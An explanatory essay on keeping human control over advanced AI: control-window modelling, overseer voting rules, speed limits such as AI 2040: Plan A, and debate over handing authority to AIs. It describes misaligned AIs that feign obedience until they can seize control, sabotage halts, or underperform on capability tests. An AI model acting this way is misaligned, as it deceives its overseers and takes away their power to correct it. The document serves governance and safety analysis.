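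The table probably underestimates how long control lasts in a slow takeoff. An AI that is still weak can win a contest without ending human control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and people can learn from the defeat. A patient AI would also avoid contests it expected to lose, so it might wait three years before making an attempt. In the slowest case, control could plausibly last between six and forty months, depending on how soon a single defeat would end it.

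### What the voting rule can save

The choice between a stop rule and a continue rule matters most when few votes remain. In the earlier voting example, where each overseer spots a danger half the time, a single vote halts a dangerous AI 15% of the time if ten members must agree to stop it, and 85% of the time if ten must agree to let it continue. If votes are independent, a committee that makes two decisions during a three-month takeoff would halt the AI at least once in 28% of cases under the stop rule and 98% under the continue rule. With forty decisions, it would almost certainly halt the AI at least once under either rule.

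In the eleven-day takeoff, the committee can't complete even one ordinary decision, so under a stop rule the AI keeps running. Under a continue rule, its permission might expire before the overseers lose control, depending on the renewal dates. Permission that lasts a week is certain to expire in time. If it lasts a month and takeoff starts at a random point in that month, the chance is only about one in four.

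At least six overseers must also suspect the danger by then. Otherwise, ten members will renew the permission and the default will never apply. The halt must also work. If enough members refuse to renew 85% of the time, and the halt works 80% of those times, the AI stops in 68% of cases, even though the committee had no time to meet. A misaligned AI would try to make both the refusal and a successful halt less likely.

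A halt can fail even if the AI doesn't resist it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for AI agents, especially when an agent has already done something irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. If an AI has written software that thousands of companies now run, switching the AI off leaves the software running. The overseers would need to halt the AI before its work spread that far, so they may have less time to act than the model implies.

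### An AI that accepts correction

The model also assumes that the AI is trying to evade its overseers' control. A corrigible AI wouldn't do this, so ten votes would stop it however much more capable than its overseers it became.

But effective control also requires overseers to base their decisions on their own judgment, and corrigibility doesn't ensure that they do. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives an example from AI-assisted targeting in war. Officers spent as little as twenty seconds on each output before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They didn't examine or understand how the system had classified people. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,440 outputs in an eight-hour day. The officers could have refused any of them, but they had little basis for doing so.

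The overseers of a corrigible AI wouldn't have to review everything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a person and an AI as two players and examines when oversight is worth the effort. It proves that minimising oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees if certain structural conditions hold. Fifteen people could then concentrate on the most serious decisions, but someone would first have to show that their AI met the conditions.

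The table shows combinations of how fast AI improves and whether it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. The misaligned AI is assumed to resist correction, although an AI could have the wrong goals and still accept correction.

| | Corrigible AI | Misaligned AI that resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Votes take effect. The overseers have years to learn what they are approving, but may become dependent on the AI or stop looking closely. | Control may last for years if the overseers keep learning and no early defeat is fatal. They have many chances to find the fault. |
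| **Fast takeoff** | Votes still take effect, but within weeks or months the overseers may be approving proposals they don't understand. | Control lasts for weeks or a few months. The overseers get a couple of decisions at most, and may depend on a halt they set up beforehand. |

If a misaligned AI improves slowly, the voting threshold and the default could matter a great deal, because the overseers have real decisions to make and can still catch the AI. If it improves fast, the overseers' preparations before takeoff matter more than their votes during it.

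A committee could estimate roughly how fast its AI was improving, but it might not be able to tell whether the AI was corrigible. A misaligned system that expected to take control later would obey every order in the meantime, so the committee would seem to be in the left-hand column until it was too late to correct the system.

### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race without putting numbers on it. They define the capability-control gap as

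*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

where the first term is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and the second is people's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They stress that the two terms have no common scale, so the subtraction is only a way of organising questions.

The control-window model avoids this problem by scoring both sides on the same contests. The gap between their scores starts at −400 and rises by *v* − *u* points a month. But this works only for one kind of contest, and the notion of control in question is much broader than winning it. For example, a committee that removed the AI's internet access would gain control without getting better at catching the AI.

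Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a widening gap does not yet mean control has failed, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. In the model, a lead that shrinks from 2,000 points to 1,900 is still ample for forty contests, but a steady lead of 400 is not.

Its most serious simplification is using one scale for every skill. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Stanford HAI notes that AI has won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test got 50.6% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Broad scores can also mislead about practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met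 the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that topped its index.

The overseers' work also takes several skills. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides it into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Suppose the overseers were 400 points ahead at finding flaws in code but 200 points behind at resisting persuasion. Their average lead would be 100 points, but the AI could still persuade them to approve actions they should reject. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend separately assessing each way oversight can fail.

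Steady growth is another doubtful assumption. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year only since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models that don't reason, it rises 6 points a year. If a committee planned for a *v* of 10 and *v* then rose in the same proportion, the committee would keep control for about 17 months instead of 40.

Growth that feeds on itself would be harder to plan for. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an 18-month takeoff from the automated coder to AI that beats top experts in every scientific field. By the end, research would go ten times as fast as at the beginning even with the same computing power, and computing power also grows. These settings imply that half of the gain in capability comes in the last three months. If the overseers' lead shrank in proportion to that gain and ran out at month 18, they would still have about 200 points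 at month 15. A committee that assumed steady progress would then expect control to last another 15 months, when only three remained.

Progress could also come in jumps. An AI that gained 300 points once a year would have the same average *v* as one that gained 25 every month. The AI with yearly jumps would stay behind the overseers for 24 months rather than 16, but their chance of winning would then drop from 64% to 24% with a single release. Testing each new model before giving it any power would help if the tests could measure the jump.

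Li and colleagues show how much the size of each improvement could affect the warning time. Their model of accelerating progress ends at an "explosion", where capability becomes infinite and the formula stops making sense. They ask when an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives, could tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer can tell after about 6.6 months on average, with ten months left before the explosion. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two left. These settings are illustrative, and a real committee would see less than the ideal observer.

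Even if the committee knew the model's settings exactly, its margin of error would stay the same percentage of the time left as the explosion approached. Li and colleagues conclude that plans should be based on the current doubling time instead of calendar dates. A committee could therefore schedule its reviews by measured gains in capability, so it would meet more often as the AI improved faster.

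## Limiting the speed of growth and ending human control

Overseers who can't keep up with an AI could slow it down. In the control-window model, overseers who learn nothing would stay in control fourteen months longer if a vote cut the AI's gain from 200 points a month to 25. That is far more time than they could gain by learning from experience in a fast takeoff.

Speed is also easier to judge than most of what a superintelligence might propose. Fifteen overseers can check how many chips a company used for training, or how long it waited between models, without following the AI's reasoning. But they need to set the limit early, while the AI is too weak to get around it and they can still check its advice.

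A committee with rivals can't set the speed of AI growth alone. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a pause by the United States might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. As a result, everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

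### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for slowing AI development worldwide is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. In its scenario, other countries act in their own interests and cheat when they would gain from it.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote a little of Plan A, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, on terms that protect each country even if the other tries to cheat. They take control of new chips at the few companies and factories that can make them. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5%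 of existing chips. The new chips and the ones they find then go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap if it works. China has a reason to sign an agreement because it also fears losing control and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

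From the early 2030s, the two countries let companies train better AIs under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. Safety during this pause depends mainly on containment. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying an AI out through them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything it does. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the pause comes before AI reaches that level.

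The contained AIs then work on alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes first making expert-level AIs honest and cooperative, though this would not yet be guaranteed in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would then be used to develop systems that people can understand better or even prove safe.

In Plan A, people hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, if they are very confident that the AIs are aligned. A president would still make day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Under the fifteen overseers' arrangement, people keep the most serious decisions and leave the routine ones to the AI. Plan A does the opposite because it considers people the greater danger once the AIs are trustworthy.

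Even with this slowdown, change would be very fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

### Why about a decade

The paper rejects a faster schedule because it leaves too little time to solve alignment and for society to adjust. It also opposes waiting much longer, for less obvious reasons.

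International agreements like Plan A can fall apart. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted a few decades between them, but Russia and the United States let New START lapse in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years by Alexander's count. If Plan A collapsed after several years, the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as when the plan began, so the race would restart at a faster pace. To prevent this, the plan would require the countries to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it broke down.

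Another reason is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors don't find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That time depends on how much algorithms improve. Without better algorithms, a job that would occupy all the world's AI chips for a year at the start of the deal would take the hidden chips roughly 67 years. Improvements made during the job would shorten it.

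| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time the hidden chips need |
|---|---|
| None | 67 years |
| 1.3 times | 11 years |
| 1.7 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times, the recent pace | 4 years |

These figures don't come from the project's own, much fuller model, and they don't account for chips wearing out. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Still, a deal that controlled chips but let algorithms improve at their recent pace would probably run out of time well before 2040.

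Better algorithms could also make inspections harder. If they one day allowed an academic laboratory to train a dangerous AI on its own computers, inspectors would have to search far more places than a few giant data centres, and preventing cheating might require intrusive surveillance.

### Doubts about the plan

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubts that governments can slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the critic's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems cleverer, but standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because they care about a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method.

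Halving the recent pace would mean improvement by a factor of about 1.7 each year. By the arithmetic above, the hidden chips would finish in under seven years, which is too soon for a pause that lasts until 2040.

Plan A's main proposal for slowing AI progress is to make companies publish everything about their research except the trained models' weights. Companies would then have less reason to fund research, because they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves. But a company might still profit by using its discovery first, and anyone could apply a published method to models whose weights are already public. A Plan A co-author has since accepted, on a podcast, that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

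Regulation depends on officials acting on warnings. In the critic's story, a test suggests that the new method makes models more likely to scheme, but the regulator takes another month to tell the President, who is busy with a war and a conference. Plan A's appendix on possible failures describes similar cases, in which the monitoring works but officials defer to companies or underestimate the risk in a safety case. Governments might prevent such failures by agreeing beforehand that a particular test result would automatically freeze the ceiling, but better instruments would not prevent them.

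The same critic would rather dismantle the chip industry by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories use. If the deal failed, countries might need 10–20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheater a much bigger advantage if few others existed. The critic thinks that spies would probably find the hidden chips, and that most would break after about five years anyway.

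The critic's version looks easier to enforce because governments can count factories more easily than ideas. But it gives up the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on for alignment research. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the research people could do without those AIs, and Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone would finish it in a decade.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a different objection, about bargaining power. It argues that two countries can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who should lead. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the US is least likely to accept. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. With verification, each country can check that the other is keeping its promises, but they still have to agree on what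 to promise.

Kokotajlo replies that AI threatens the country that owns it much more than nuclear weapons do. A country's missiles are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when their staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that rivals can work together without trust, but the two countries were fighting a common enemy, and many officials still doubt that AI is one.

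### A halt or a yearly limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Its training limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Countries would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴, which would need their approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit for new models would be lower than what companies have already used. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

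A fixed limit on the computing power used for training gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that needs 27 times as much computing today. The proposal therefore also bans some AI research. The ban makes the proposal more robust than a limit on chips alone, but it requires governments to police what scientists study and publish. According to the proposal itself, the political will for it does not yet exist.

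OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a milder approach, in which the leading developers could agree, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how much AI capability grows each year. OpenAI thought that stopping altogether would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail, because the cost of building superintelligence was falling and the number of developers was rising. Plan A's rising ceiling resembles this yearly limit, but Plan A adds inspections and an eventual pause.

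A yearly limit needs a measure of capability. On Epoch AI's index, for example, governments might allow 14 points a year, the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.2's five-point jump would have used more than a third of that at once. A company could even use a whole year's allowance in one release, which could suddenly leave the overseers far behind. A limit on each release would help prevent this, but not if an AI deliberately did badly on the tests. Regulators would therefore also want to count chips, since an AI can't change that count by underperforming.

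### What has political backing

On 28 July 2026, staff at rival laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

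Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the statement had 1,224 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Support was much stronger among senior figures than among staff overall, but it was far from universal. Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it as much as experts disagree about AI.

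The signatories' request is modest and commits them to very little, but it matters because nobody could enforce a more ambitious one today. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. But according to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story, and American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China.

In September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework, verifiable by outsiders, for pacing development. They expected AI to move faster than governments. But a private deal between competitors might break antitrust law, a problem that one OpenAI signatory of the July statement had already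 raised.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is six times as long as a three-month takeoff, so the law would have to pass well before anyone was sure it was necessary.

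SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, proposes the most specific limits. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research, and make them wait for a set period before using a new model to do that research. With a three-month wait, ten successive models that each helped to build the next would take at least two and a half years, however capable they were. The bill therefore targets the software loop directly. Lifland and colleagues support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the bill could allow speed limits and even absolute limits on capability, which the government would adjust over time.

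Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is broader and vaguer. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced subjects don't include a speed limit. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the United States and China said they would resume official AI safety talks after a two-year gap, but talks fall far short of joint control of chips.

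As of December 2026, none of these efforts has produced a binding limit on how fast AI capability may grow.

### Should people ever hand over authority?

A speed limit postpones the question of how the human-governed period should end. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that leaders will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. AIs could then control their own data centres and be able to seize power, while people still insist on approving decisions that the AIs would make better.

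Leaders might have good reasons to hand over trust to an AI. An arms race could become so dangerous that relying on an imperfect AI was safer than continuing it. Two governments that don't believe each other's promises might also let an AI enforce their agreement, if both had evidence that it would do so faithfully. One commenter on the draft thinks a handover could be right even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. Another urges people not to treat such a handover as normal. Both have a point, because a handover may be the best choice in a desperate situation, but people who expect to make that choice have less reason to avoid the situation.

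*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs even without an emergency, because AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with an intelligence explosion. It is a personal guest post, written under a pseudonym by a then visiting scholar at Forethought. Nearly all past societies committed moral atrocities they didn't recognise, and ours probably does too. AIs that took moral arguments seriously and revised their values might avoid such errors, which could matter enormously if the future contains vast numbers of conscious digital minds.

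Before this handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be excellent at philosophy, far more intelligent than people, stable in their preferences, and willing to change their values for good reasons. They should also have made good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent time advising people on the most serious matters.

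Two of these conditions, that an AI has good values and that it is willing to revise them, are in tension. If the AI might revise its values, evidence that they are good today is less useful for predicting what they will be next year, so overseers would have to trust the way it reasons as well as its present conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about most of the questions involved, so they might reward arguments for being persuasive rather than correct.

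The size of the promised benefit also depends on guesses. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world. Without a handover, they expect a world that nobody steers by any moral view, and they guess it would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. Taken literally, these numbers imply that a handover with a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the best world would be worthwhile, even if it otherwise destroyed everything. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble. But someone who thought human government would achieve half of what is possible would need a better than even chance of success before accepting a handover.

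Many people would object that they have a right to govern themselves, however well an AI might govern them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already delegate power to representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. This compromise is attractive if the AIs can be relied on to respect it. The comparison with representatives is weaker, because voters can remove a government at the next election but might be unable to remove a superintelligence.

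This is also the best argument for never handing over control. People who keep control can still decide to give it up later, but they may not be able to take it back once they have. Burnham has called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks permanent control would be infeasible, since AIs would be so much more capable and competition would favour those who relied on them. Even a 1% chance of losing control each year would amount to about a 63% chance over a century.

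| Choice | What its supporters need to show | Why it is hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over trust | The AI would not abuse power that people couldn't take back | A scheming AI would behave well until it had that power |
| Hand over decisions | The AI judges better than people on questions without quick answers | Results come late, and nobody sees how the alternative would have gone |
| Let the AI revise its moral aims | Its reflection leads to better values | People have no agreed answers to check it against |
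| Never hand over | People can keep control and stop rival projects indefinitely | A good record so far says little about much stronger AIs |

Alexander points out that a longer delay lowers the risk from AI but gives nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers more time to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a handover today has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year. If there is a 1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that an aligned AI would prevent, people should wait seven years. If the chance is 0.1%, they should wait seventeen. If research stops reducing the risk, waiting longer doesn't make people safer, though they might still prefer to govern themselves.

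### Who should judge the evidence

Requiring a supermajority of the fifteen overseers to approve a handover has some advantages. A high threshold suits a decision that people may be unable to reverse, and if humans stay in charge by default, a minority could block a handover it thought premature.

But their votes would mix the question of whether an AI is trustworthy with the question of whether people want to live under its authority. The first is a question of fact, and fifteen people relying on the same file can't be more reliable than the file. The second isn't a technical question, and the overseers have no special right to answer it for everyone else. They would also have their own interests. Some might delay because they enjoyed holding power, and others might hurry if they expected the AI to favour them.

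The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until two separate conditions are met: broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The same conditions could apply to handing control to an AI. Independent technical teams would assess the AI, and legislatures or referendums would decide whether to accept its authority. The overseers could keep a veto in case new evidence appeared between the assessment and the decision.

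Requiring more than one approval catches more mistakes but also blocks more good proposals. If a technical panel and the overseers would each wrongly approve an untrustworthy AI 10% of the time, and they judged independently, both would do so only 1% of the time. If each approved a trustworthy AI 80% of the time, both would approve it 64% of the time. Rejecting a trustworthy AI more often seems acceptable while people have time to wait, since they can consider it again the following year.

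Human overseers could also hand over one power at a time. An AI that could only veto a nuclear launch would have less authority than one that could launch the weapons itself. The overseers could also make the AI's authority expire each year, so that it would have to earn it again. An expiry date protects people only while they can still enforce it, so the overseers should hand over control of the AI's data centres and the training of its successors last.
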